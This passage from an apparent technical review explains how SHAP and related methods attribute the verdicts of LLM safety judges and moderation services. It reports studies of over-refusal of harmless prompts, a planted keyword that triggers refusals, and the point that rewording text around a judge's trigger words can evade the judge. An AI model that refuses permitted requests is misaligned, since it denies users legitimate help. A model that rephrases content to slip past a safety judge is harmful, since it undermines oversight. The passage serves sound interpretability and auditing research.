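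This comparison is slightly unfair to SHAP, because the averages came only from hateful sentences. SHAP values from the false alarms might have revealed the first classifier's flaw. Still, Balkır and colleagues learned more from the same hateful sentences by calculating two scores. A word's necessity measures how often the verdict changes when a language model replaces the word, alone or with others. Its sufficiency measures how often the verdict stays the same when the word is kept and the model replaces other parts of the sentence. Both scores need only hard labels, with about 100 edited texts per word.

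"Muslims" had a sufficiency of 0.82 for the classifier with many false alarms and 0.41 for the other. The second classifier depended more on the word appearing alongside something hateful. In the published figures for all twelve combinations of classifier and group, the false-alarm rate has a correlation of 0.95 with sufficiency and 0.76 with the average SHAP value.

### Testing a suspected trigger with matched texts

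A high pooled attribution suggests that a word may influence the judge's verdicts. One can test this by writing pairs of texts that differ only in that word and sending both to the judge. For "kill", the pairs should include harmless and harmful contexts, as in this invented example.

| Text | With "kill" | With "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| How do I ___ a frozen process? | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| I am going to ___ my neighbour. | 0.95 | 0.15 |

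The word adds 0.68 to the harmless question's score, so this judge has a problem. A better judge would show a large difference only in the second row.

One pair isn't enough, because "stop" has its own associations. A developer could write 50 questions and vary the replacement between "stop", "end" and "close". If the judge returns hard labels, only the pairs where it flags one version but not the other are informative. Suppose it flags only the "kill" version in 12 pairs and only the replacement in one. An exact McNemar test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, gives a p-value of 0.003. The test takes 100 calls, about 5% of the number KernelSHAP makes by default for a single response of 20 sentences.

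Ordinary wording can also influence a judge's verdicts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) defines a refusal trigger as the wording left in a harmful training prompt after the explicitly harmful parts are removed. If many harmful training prompts open with "Write a detailed guide to", a model might learn to refuse harmless requests that open the same way. A list of dangerous words wouldn't include that phrase, but pooled attributions could reveal it, preferably if they are calculated for phrases rather than single words.

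Researchers can also plant a trigger. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained several models with a refusal statement tied to one chosen keyword. Each model complied less often with prompts about its keyword and about as often as before with prompts in the other categories. A judge trained this way would be a good test of pooled SHAP values, because researchers would already know which keyword influences its verdicts.

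### Identity terms in commercial moderation

The most relevant audit for an outsider is *Lost in Moderation*, by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025). They tested moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus Perspective from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, using only the services' outputs. They applied SHAP to the services' mistakes on two hate-speech datasets, HateXplain and ToxiGen, treating each word as a unit and replacing removed words with a mask token. They then grouped similar words, such as "woman" and "female", and averaged the attributions within each group, separately for false alarms and missed hate speech. This took more than a million queries, even though they left out correct verdicts.

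Many of the words that contributed most to false alarms were identity terms. For OpenAI's service on ToxiGen, the top five words were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". For Google's, 26 of the top 50 were identity terms. In missed hate speech, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" pushed the verdict towards harmless. Much of ToxiGen's hate speech is implicit and contains no slurs, so a few pleasant words could be enough to change the verdict.

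These lists don't show how often a word causes a false alarm. OpenAI's service flagged 5.6% of the harmless ToxiGen sentences and Google's flagged 39.1%, but a list of top words looks much the same in either case. The lists also leave out every harmless sentence that contained "gay" and passed.

Two of the researchers read about 2,000 of the mistakes with the SHAP values highlighted. Neutral sentences in which only the identity term stood out ranged from 6% of false alarms for Perspective to 27% for Microsoft. The readers used the highlights to sort the sentences, so these percentages aren't an independent check on SHAP.

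To create matched texts, Hartmann and colleagues took about 35,000 sentences containing one of 34 identity terms and swapped the term for a counterpart from the dominant group. The average hate score was 0.24 higher with "gay" than with its counterpart, which supports the SHAP result. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall, even though its list included identity terms. The score differences were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, where other words had already pushed the score near its maximum.

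The swap results didn't always match the other evidence. Google's service had very high false-alarm rates for harmless text about Muslims, but swapping the identity term showed no large bias. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that other words in those texts, such as "Islam", may have caused the false alarms.

The choice of counterpart could also explain it. A swap measures only the difference between two words, so if the counterpart of "Muslim" was "Christian" and the service reacted to both, the difference would be small. "Christians" was one of the top words in Google's false alarms on HateXplain. A third version of each sentence, with a neutral word such as "people", would help tell these explanations apart.

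### Trigger words in exaggerated refusals

Chatbots make safety judgements when they refuse requests. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) built the Exaggerated Safety Benchmark (XSB) to study refusals of harmless prompts. It has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, each annotated with the words that might cause a refusal. The researchers used three methods to find the words behind Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and compared the results with the annotations.

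| Method | Match with annotated words | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.82 | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | 0.76 | Weights and gradients |
| Feature ablation | 0.71 | Outputs |

Feature ablation is leave-one-out applied to tokens. Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real prompt.

SHAP's lead is encouraging but may be fragile. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 91.6% of the safe prompts, so there were only about 29 false refusals to explain. The score also measures how plausible the explanations are, not how faithful they are to the model's behaviour.

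Other results in the study show why a list of alarming words isn't enough. One of the tested models, Qwen2-VL, refused 40% of safe prompts that paired a violent verb with a harmless target, such as strangling a tangle of Christmas lights. It refused none of the requests for definitions and facts, including one about the chemical composition of sarin gas. (The paper's text gives this model an overall refusal rate of 57.2% on safe prompts, but its table gives 27.4%. The higher figure matches the rate for role-play prompts alone.)

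XSB also includes matched prompts, but unlike the "kill" and "stop" pairs, they keep the suspected trigger and change the context. For example, the unsafe counterpart of the Christmas lights prompt asks how to strangle a person. This tests whether the model takes the target into account. Changing "strangle" to "untangle" would test whether the verb caused the refusal.

Yuan and colleagues then used the words found by SHAP to reduce refusals in four Llama models. They told the model to ignore the words, had a language model rephrase the prompt, or reduced the model's attention to the words and adjusted its output probabilities. They measured compliance rates, averaged across the four models.

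| Mitigation | Safe prompts | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 50.3% |
| Instruction to ignore the word | 93.0% | 52.6% |
| Rephrasing | 97.7% | 53.3% |
| Attention steering | 95.7% | 61.0% |

Rephrasing eliminated about three-quarters of the false refusals and raised compliance with unsafe prompts by three points. Attention steering eliminated fewer false refusals and raised compliance with unsafe prompts by eleven points. The paper describes all three methods as needing no access to the model's parameters, but changing a model's attention requires access to its internals.

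The study doesn't compare these results with rephrasing that ignores SHAP, so it can't show how much finding the trigger words helped. The operator of a separate safety judge has reason to hesitate before copying the best method, because rewriting a text to avoid the words a judge reacts to is also a way to evade the judge.

### Which check failed a text

Some judges apply a checklist of yes/no questions, and an operator may care more about which question causes false alarms than about which word does. Here the checks replace the units, and the text stays unchanged. Suppose a judge passes a response only if it passes every check. For a coalition $T$ of checks, let the payoff be 1 if the response passes all the checks in $T$, and 0 otherwise. Every response passes an empty checklist, so the baseline is 1.

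Now add the checks in random order. A passed check never changes the payoff, so it gets zero. A failed check lowers the payoff from 1 to 0 only if it comes before all the other failed checks, because after that the response has already failed. If there are $k$ failed checks, each has a $1/k$ chance of coming first:

$$\phi_j = \begin{cases} -1/k & \text{if check } j \text{ failed} \\ 0 & \text{if check } j \text{ passed} \end{cases}$$

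The attributions add up to −1, the change from the empty checklist to the full one. If a response fails two of eight checks, each failed check gets −0.5. Leave-one-out would give both zero, since the response still fails when the operator deletes only one of them.

This calculation needs no extra calls to the judge, because the judge's answers to the individual checks determine the verdict of every shorter checklist. It assumes that the judge would answer each check the same way without the others.

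*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result with the opposite sign. Its payoff is 1 when any check in the coalition fails, so each of the $k$ failed checks gets $+1/k$. The paper then sums each check's values over outputs with known labels. The sum over flawed outputs is the check's catch credit, and the sum over correct outputs is its false-fail blame. The paper also counts each check's unique catches, which are the flawed outputs that only that check failed.

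The main test data were 108 reports on security weaknesses in invented cloud systems, 36 correct and 72 flawed. Asgari and colleagues also used 146 summaries from the SummEdits dataset and 160 answers and summaries from RAGTruth, both with human labels. The judges were Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

The content of the checklist mattered far more than the choice of judge. In an experiment on 72 reports, the same judge passed 95.8% of the correct reports when using hand-written checklists and 4.2% when using model-written ones. It failed every flawed report with both. Most of the false fails came from checks for things the task didn't require, such as advice on fixing the problem. Switching between the three judges usually changed the results by only a few points.

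Long checklists can also be too strict even when every check looks reasonable. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs, independently of one another, only about 60% of correct outputs will pass all ten.

The attributions show where these problems lie. In the full set of 108 reports, the hand-written checks received credit for catches equivalent to 60 reports and blame equivalent to one. A first draft of model-written checks received blame equivalent to 34 reports, out of a possible 36.

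When Asgari and colleagues had models repeatedly revise the checklists without seeing labels, the models often deleted the wrong checks. Of the 186 checks they deleted, 78 had a unique catch and only two had any blame.

The researchers then used the attributions to accept or reject each revision. Their rule blocked revisions that deleted a check that alone had caught a flaw, or added a check blamed for errors. This kept most checklists from becoming too strict, but it couldn't protect a check for a flaw that appeared in only one labelled report, because setting that report aside for testing left no evidence that the check was useful. A second rule, which froze all checks written by people or derived from labels, mostly solved this problem. With both rules, nine of ten series of revisions stayed within five points of their starting quality.

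The independence assumption held up well. The judge changed 2.1% to 3.5% of its answers when the same check appeared in a longer or shorter list, compared with up to 3.2% when the researchers reran the same list. But all the judges came from one model family, and none of the tasks involved labelling harmful content.

An operator of a safety checklist could still use the method directly on a few hundred labelled responses. If the method assigns most of the blame to one check, such as "Does the response include a warning?", that check is the first one to rewrite. To see which sentences made a response fail the check, the explainer can run ordinary SHAP on the response's text, with the judge's answer to the check as the payoff.

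### Learning the judge's rules from its verdicts

When a judge returns only an overall verdict, there are no separate checks that the verdict can be attributed to. Two recent methods are instead meant to produce a written set of rules that such a judge seems to follow. Neither uses Shapley values or needs access to the judge's internals.

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) introduces GloVE, which builds rules describing a judge's behaviour from explanations of single verdicts. In the paper's example, a judge wrongly flags a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. A language model suggests concepts for and against the verdict, and LIME finds the words that influenced it. Another language model discards any concept that those words don't support. The resulting explanation is that the prompt is harmful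 because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

GloVE then merges similar concepts from many explanations under broader labels. It uses a separate tool to check that the original concepts imply the new label, which helps avoid labels that are too broad or wrong. The "despite" part is useful for false alarms because it preserves context that an average over words would lose.

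The researchers tested the rules on two guard models and seven datasets. The rules matched Granite Guardian's verdicts on 71% to 98% of texts and Llama Guard's on 57% to 97%. The highest figures are weak evidence for the rules, because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, and a single rule that called everything harmful would also agree with a good judge on them. On XSTest, which also includes harmless prompts, agreement was 74% with Granite Guardian and 60% with Llama Guard.

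GELPE, an older method that fits a decision tree to important words, never matched Granite Guardian's verdicts more often than GloVE did. It matched Llama Guard's verdicts more often than GloVE did on five of the seven datasets, but its F1 score on XSTest was only 0.08, which suggests that it labelled nearly everything there harmless.

Gajcin and colleagues also paraphrased the texts and report that GloVE's accuracy fell by at most 0.10. This stability can be a sign that the rules no longer describe the judge, although the researchers count it as a strength. Faithful rules would become less accurate when the judge does. But when the researchers added unrelated text around prompts from one dataset, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 0.29, while the accuracy of the rules meant to describe it rose by 0.04.

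In a small user study, 18 people tried to predict a judge's verdicts on ten prompts. Those who saw GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those who saw GELPE's were right 58% of the time, a difference that was not significant. Both groups did only slightly better than guessing between the two possible verdicts.

The second method needs only a collection of texts and labels, so it can work from an existing log. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to compile 483 safety-related concepts, such as "ammunition", and an embedding model to mark which ones were present in each text. They then fitted a simple model, which they call an annotator policy model, to predict the annotator's label from those concepts. The annotator can be a person or a language model. One version of the model adds up non-negative weights,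 and the other uses rules such as "unsafe if concepts A and B are both present".

On held-out responses about drugs and weapons, the weighted version matched the labels of five language models 73% to 82% of the time. On a broader dataset, the rule version was 76% to 80% accurate, but it caught only 48% to 62% of the responses the language models labelled unsafe. An auditor who relied on these rules would miss the reasons for many "unsafe" verdicts.

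The researchers also tested whether the method could recover policies they had set themselves. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. When they compared the two fitted models, the concepts found only in the first were about drugs and those found only in the second were about weapons, as expected. An operator could compare a judge before and after an upgrade in the same way.

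In a third check, GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts the fitted model relied on. The annotator's new label matched the fitted model's prediction for most of the edited texts. But some edits only added a disclaimer, so they weren't a clean test of the concept.

The design is limited in how it handles false alarms because concepts can only make a text less safe. The weighted version, for example, can't learn that a computing context makes "kill" harmless. The rule version can partly get around this by requiring "kill" to appear with a human target.

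Oesterling and colleagues used the method to fit models to 123 human raters, who had each labelled 350 conversations. The raters' task was to judge the chatbot's response, but the rules fitted to some raters depended on what the user had said, which suggests that they were rating the whole conversation. Safety judges could make the same mistake. If an operator found similar rules for a judge that is supposed to assess only the response, they could confirm the problem by editing the user's messages while keeping the response fixed.

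## What an attribution can and cannot say about why a response was labelled unsafe

Attributions and fitted rules both describe how a judge's outputs vary with its inputs. Readers usually want a stronger statement, such as "the judge blocked this response because it contains a threat". This could mean that deleting the threat would unblock the response, or that the judge applied its rule against threats. The two readings need different evidence, and the judge's outputs alone can't provide all of it.

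### Five claims, from the easiest to the hardest

| Claim | Evidence it takes | Is output-only access enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting this sentence changes the verdict | The judge's output for the edited text | Yes, with one extra call |
| This sentence has a large average effect when the explainer deletes sentences | Shapley values, exact or with an error estimate | Yes |
| The judge applied its rule against threats | Texts that separate threats from what usually comes with them, and edits to the judge's policy | Partly |
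| The judge first detects violent verbs and then looks for a target | Experiments on the judge's internals | No |
| The response is harmful | A definition of harm and someone competent to apply it | No |

Checking a single edit takes one call to the judge and hardly needs an explainer. The three-sentence response stays blocked after the explainer deletes S1, the threat, so it would be wrong to tell the user that S1 alone got it blocked. This result covers only the deletion, and testing a softer version of S1 takes another call.

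SHAP supports a claim about average effects, provided the claim states the payoff, removal rule and baseline. The claim applies only to the response being explained. Sheh stresses in *SHAP and the Reason for Explanation* that the estimate is valid only for a specific instance.

A phrase's attribution doesn't show which concept the judge reacted to. If "I will find you and hurt you" has a high attribution, the judge may be reacting to the threat or just to the verb "hurt", and the attribution is the same either way. Testing the judge on texts that contain one without the other can help distinguish these explanations, as in this invented test.

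| Text | Threat | Violent verb | Probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I will find you and hurt you. | Yes | Yes | 0.90 |
| I know which school your children go to. Be careful. | Yes | No | 0.85 |
| Too much salt will hurt the plants. | No | Yes | 0.03 |

These scores rule out a judge that reacts only to the verb, but not one that reacts to any sentence about the reader's private life, since both high-scoring texts address the reader. Each new text can eliminate a rival explanation, but there is always another. Such a test can support the claim that the judge's verdicts followed the presence of a threat in 40 matched texts.

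Deleting a policy clause from the judge's instructions is less informative when the score doesn't fall. Another clause, such as one on harassment, may cover the same text, just as a second threat in a response can keep the score high when the first is removed. A judge fine-tuned on the policy may also keep applying a clause after it is deleted.

More queries can't reveal the judge's internal process. Two judges could return the same probability for every possible text, even if one compares the text with stored examples of threats and the other works out who is threatening whom. Every attribution and every deletion test would be the same for both. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. Closing that gap requires studying the model's internal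 mechanisms. Even then, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out, finding information in a network's activations doesn't settle what researchers may conclude from it.

A SHAP attribution can help explain how the judge works without showing whether the response is harmful. For example, SHAP can correctly trace an unsafe label to the word "killing" even though the question is harmless.

### Three judges with the same attributions

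Even claims about edits can be wrong when they are inferred from the attributions. Suppose three judges assess a response with two sentences, A and B. One flags the response if it contains either sentence, one only if it contains both, and one adds half a point for each.

| | Either is enough | Only both together | Half for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff with neither sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff with A alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
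| Payoff with B alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Payoff with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attribution of B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payoff after deleting A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

There are only two orders in which to add the sentences, so A's Shapley value is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(A,B) - v(B)\right]$$

All three judges return 0 for the empty text and 1 for the full response. Substituting these numbers gives

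$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(A) - v(B)\right]$$

If the two sentences, A and B, get the same score on their own, each is attributed 0.5, whatever that score is. The score after deleting A is $v(B)$, which cancels out of the attributions, so it can't be recovered from them. A larger sampling budget wouldn't help, because these attributions are already exact.

A developer who wants the response to pass must delete both sentences if the judge flags either one, but needs to delete only one if the judge flags the response only when both are present.

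The problem grows with the length of the response. A response of 20 sentences has 1,048,576 payoffs, which SHAP reduces to 20 attributions, so a vast number of different judges must share any given explanation. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, identify a large family of such cases, in which the payoff is zero unless every unit is present and every unit therefore gets an equal share. Their example is a model that multiplies independent inputs with mean zero. Each of $d$ inputs gets $1/d$ of the output, even if one is a hundred times larger than the rest.

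The explainer has usually computed some of the missing scores already. KernelSHAP's default budget for 20 sentences includes the 20 texts with one sentence deleted. Publishing those 20 scores next to the attributions requires no further queries to the judge and would distinguish the three judges above.

### Interaction values as a partial remedy

A Shapley interaction value measures how much the effect of one unit changes when another is present. For two sentences, it is $v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$. This is −1 for the judge that flags a response containing either sentence, +1 for the judge that flags it only when both are present, and 0 for the judge that adds the sentences' separate effects. A negative value therefore points to redundancy, and a positive one to sentences that have more effect together than separately.

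With more than two units, the interaction value averages the same calculation over the coalitions $T$ of the other units:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\left[v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)\right]$$

In the three-sentence response, the interaction between the two threats is −0.82 without the disclaimer and −0.46 with it. The average is −0.64, which correctly indicates that the threats are redundant.

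The average interaction between a threat and the disclaimer is misleading. When the other threat is absent, the disclaimer takes 0.20 off the threat's score, an interaction of −0.20. The interaction is +0.16 when the other threat is present. These average to −0.02, from which a reader would wrongly conclude that the two sentences barely affect each other.

Two judges can have the same attributions and interaction values but respond differently when a step is deleted. The dangerous-recipe judge returned 1 if at least two of the three steps were present, and each step has an attribution of 1/3. Any two steps have an interaction of +1 when the third is missing and −1 when it is present, which average to an interaction value of 0. A judge that adds 1/3 for each step present has the same attributions and interaction values. But if a developer deletes one step, the recipe judge still returns 1,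 while the adding judge returns 0.67.

Calculating values for groups of three does separate these two judges, giving −2 for one and 0 for the other. But if we calculate values for groups of every size, there are as many values as coalitions, so the summary is no shorter than the data. Twenty sentences already have 190 pairs, more than most reviewers would read.

Testing only the three sentences with the largest attributions takes fewer calls to the judge. The rest of the response stays in place, and the judge is sent all eight combinations of keeping or deleting those three. The results can be read without a formula and show directly which deletions would unblock the response.

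### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a much more general result about what attributions reveal, covering any method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency, and linearity is the stronger form of additivity, so SHAP meets both conditions. Integrated gradients also meets them. The theorems also require the class of possible models to be moderately rich, which neural networks easily satisfy.

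Under these conditions, someone who infers a model's behaviour from the attributions alone may do no better than random guessing. The theorems treat the inference as a yes/no test, for example of whether increasing a certain feature would increase the output. If a test is guaranteed to return "yes" at least 80% of the time when the true answer is yes, then there are models for which the true answer is no and the test still returns "yes" at least 80% of the time. Its guarantee is therefore no better than that of a coin weighted to land on "yes" 80% of the time.

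A SHAP attribution compares the model's output with its average output, so it doesn't show how the output changes near the input. A single-feature example, which Kumar and colleagues use for a different purpose, illustrates this. The model is $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, and $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's average output is 0 and its output at $x = 1$ is 2. With only one feature, completeness forces the attribution to be the difference, 2. Despite this large positive attribution, raising $x$ to 2 lowers the output to 1. The straight line $f(x) = 2x$ also averages 0 and returns 2 at $x = 1$, so it has the same attribution, but its output rises to 4 at $x = 2$.

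These worst-case results show that any way of interpreting the attributions fails for some model in the class, but they don't show how often it would fail for real safety judges. If tests on many edited texts indicated that a particular judge was close to additive, its attributions would predict the effects of edits reasonably well.

The theorems also assume that each input can take a wide range of values. A sentence that the explainer either keeps or deletes has only two states, so the theorems as stated don't cover sentence deletion, and the argument about deletion rests on the two-sentence proof. The theorems matter more for rewording, because a developer who wants to soften a threat can choose from thousands of wordings. An attribution based on deleting the sentence doesn't show which of them would pass.

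Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the task concretely and then querying the model directly. Once the task is defined, evaluating the model many times can outperform more complex attribution methods. For example, a developer might want to know whether the judge would pass this response with a milder version of S1. They can write 20 milder versions and send them to the judge, which takes 20 calls and answers the question without any theory.

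SHAP is still useful in a more limited way when nobody yet knows which question to ask, because it can narrow a long response down to a few sentences worth editing.

### Is the Shapley value the right average?

Defenders of SHAP often appeal to the uniqueness theorem, which relies on the additivity axiom. Kumar and colleagues note that game theorists have described this axiom as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without it, other formulas would also satisfy the theorem's conditions. One of them gives null players nothing and splits the total equally among everyone else, so the two threats and the disclaimer would each get 0.30. That would explain the three-sentence response very badly, which is a reason to want additivity. But Kumar and colleagues argue that the Shapley value is just as uninformative about models whose inputs work only in combination,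 and the product example supports their argument.

Their other objection is that people normally ask why one thing happened rather than another, but SHAP's comparison is fixed by the baseline. With an empty response as the baseline, SHAP explains why the judge returned 0.92 rather than 0.02. A user whose message the operator has blocked is more likely to wonder why a similar message passed yesterday. Using yesterday's message as the baseline can answer this, if the two match sentence by sentence.

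Kumar and colleagues also borrow an example from philosophy about beetles that grow unusually long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. In a beetle with both mutations, neither one is necessary, so people prefer to cite the temperature as the explanation. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference fundamentally at odds with splitting the credit three ways. The conflict is smaller than it sounds, because the Shapley value also puts the temperature first. If the payoff is 1 when the wings grow long and 0 otherwise, the temperature gets 0.67 and each mutation gets 0.17. But these values can't show that the temperature was necessary and the mutations were not.

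Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that Shapley values can rank features misleadingly. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that, for some models, the exact Shapley value is zero for a relevant feature and nonzero for an irrelevant one. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they prove that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables.

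Their payoff is the model's average output over possible inputs, but the same thing can happen when an explainer deletes sentences. Suppose a judge grades severity as 0, 1 or 2, and always gives a 1 to anything framed as a film scene. A response consists of the line "Here is a scene from my horror film" and a threat.

| Sentences kept | Severity |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Film line | 1 |
| Threat | 2 |
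| Both | 1 |

The film line guarantees a grade of 1 with or without the threat, so it is relevant and the threat is irrelevant. Deleting the threat leaves the grade at 1, while deleting the film line doubles it to 2. But the film line gets an attribution of zero, because it raises the grade by 1 when added first and lowers it by 1 when added second. The threat gets the full attribution of 1. A reviewer would wrongly conclude that the threat explains the grade and the film line had no influence.

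The arithmetic is correct, and the threat does explain, on average over the two orders, why the judge's grade isn't 0. The critics question whether anyone wants that average, and they are right that a developer deciding what to edit does not.

The critics have since softened their position on Shapley values, though not on SHAP as people currently use it. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps the formula and changes the payoff, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) states that the limitations come from the payoff, not from Shapley values. The 2024 paper aims for a version of the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures voters' power in games where each coalition either wins or loses. In the horror-film example, we could say that a coalition wins if keeping it guarantees a grade of 1. The film line then gets 1 and the threat gets 0, as the critics would want.

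This repair takes many calls to the judge if its internals aren't visible. To confirm that one sentence in a 20-sentence response guarantees the verdict, an explainer would have to test it with every combination of the other 19, which takes 524,288 calls. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue for symbolic methods as a rigorous alternative to tools like SHAP, but these methods prove such guarantees by reasoning about the model's definition, which a customer of a hosted judge doesn't have.

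*Towards trustable SHAP scores* also responds to earlier critics, including Kumar and colleagues, by arguing that most of the limitations they found come from existing tools and not necessarily from the theory. That is a fair answer to complaints about how the tools estimate missing features, but it doesn't address the product example, which uses exact values.

The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends these methods more generally. It uses "explainability perfectionism" to describe the view that nobody should use a method until researchers have defined exactly what it targets. The post accepts the criticisms mainly as guidance for research and argues for using imperfect methods anyway. This seems reasonable for a developer who tests each suggestion with a direct edit, but less reasonable when the attribution is the only evidence a user's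 appeal depends on.

An explanation can also depend on the interests of whoever produces it. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) describes a company that has refused someone a loan and has little motivation to give the actual reason. Since explanation methods disagree, the company could choose the method whose explanation it likes best. Kumar and colleagues note that someone can also deliberately build a model so that perturbation-based methods give misleading explanations of it.

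### Whether explanations help readers decide

A correct attribution is useful only if it improves the reader's decisions, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Kumar and colleagues cite a survey in which many data scientists didn't understand what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. They also cite an experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct.

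One approach is to have a language model turn the attributions into written narratives. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such narratives lead to better decisions. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for human readers, and the same two models also wrote the narratives.

The task was forecasting a household's weekly electricity use. For each of 60 weeks, the readers saw a prediction, the data behind it and usually the SHAP values, with or without a narrative. In earlier work, similar narratives had scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

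| Task | Accuracy without narrative | Accuracy with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the prediction's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the output changes when the inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate a new error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a normal prediction is reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise that a prediction from corrupted data is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

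The differences in the first three rows aren't statistically significant, though the intervals are wide enough to include a modest benefit. The worrying result is in the last row, where the researchers had made past consumption implausibly low in cold weeks and implausibly high in warm ones. The narratives described the resulting SHAP values accurately but didn't mention that the data made no sense, and the readers' detection rate halved. In both of the last two rows, the narrative made readers more inclined to call a prediction reliable.

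Another experiment repeated the error-estimation task and gave some readers a narrative about the wrong week. Accuracy was 45.0% with no narrative, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90, in the same order. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence. Their data only partly support this, since the increase for the wrong narrative just missed statistical significance. In the first error-estimation experiment, adding a narrative to the SHAP values and performance figures didn't raise confidence significantly either.

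None of this involved safety judgements, and language models may respond to narratives differently from people. But Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier research on human decision-makers, including a study in which SHAP and LIME explanations led to lower accuracy than the raw data alone. A company that plans to show attributions to its reviewers could run its own trial by showing them to a random half of the reviewers, mixing known false alarms into the queue, and comparing how often each group overturns those false alarms. The risk is that a reviewer who sees an alarming sentence highlighted will uphold a block they would otherwise have questioned.

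### A model report

Here is a report on the three-sentence response, with invented results. The judge returns the same probability each time it reads the same text.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge and input | A dated version of the judge, which sees only the response |
| Verdict | 0.92 probability of "unsafe"; the operator blocks anything above 0.5 |
| Payoff | Probability of "unsafe" |
| Units | Three sentences, fixed before the first run |
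| Removal rule | Deletion |
| Baseline | 0.02, for an empty response |
| Budget | All 8 coalitions, run five times without stored answers, plus one reworded text: 41 calls |
| Attributions | S1 (threat) 0.49, S2 (threat) 0.49, S3 (disclaimer) −0.08 |
| Spread over runs | None; all five runs were identical |
| Interaction between the threats | −0.64, which indicates redundancy |
| S1 deleted | 0.70, still blocked |
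| S2 deleted | 0.70, still blocked |
| S1 and S2 deleted | 0.02, passes |
| S3 deleted | 0.96, still blocked |
| Both threats aimed at a character in a story | 0.06, passes |

The evidence supports this wording: "The judge gave this response a 0.92 probability of being unsafe. When we deleted sentences, the two threats had large and equal average effects on the score. Either threat alone is enough for a block, so deleting only one doesn't change the verdict, but deleting both does. The disclaimer lowers the score slightly. The response also passed when we aimed both threats at a character in a story."

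The operator would be wrong to say that S1 caused the block, because the response stays blocked without S1. The results fit the explanation that the judge applied its rule against threatening the reader, but one reworded text is weak evidence for this, and the operator hasn't tried deleting the rule. These 41 calls can't support the claim that the judge recognised that the author meant it, because they don't show the judge's internal process. A reviewer would still have to read the response and decide whether it breaks the policy.

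A report on a longer response would also need an interval for each attribution. If the ranking differed between runs, the report would have to base its claims on the direct edits.
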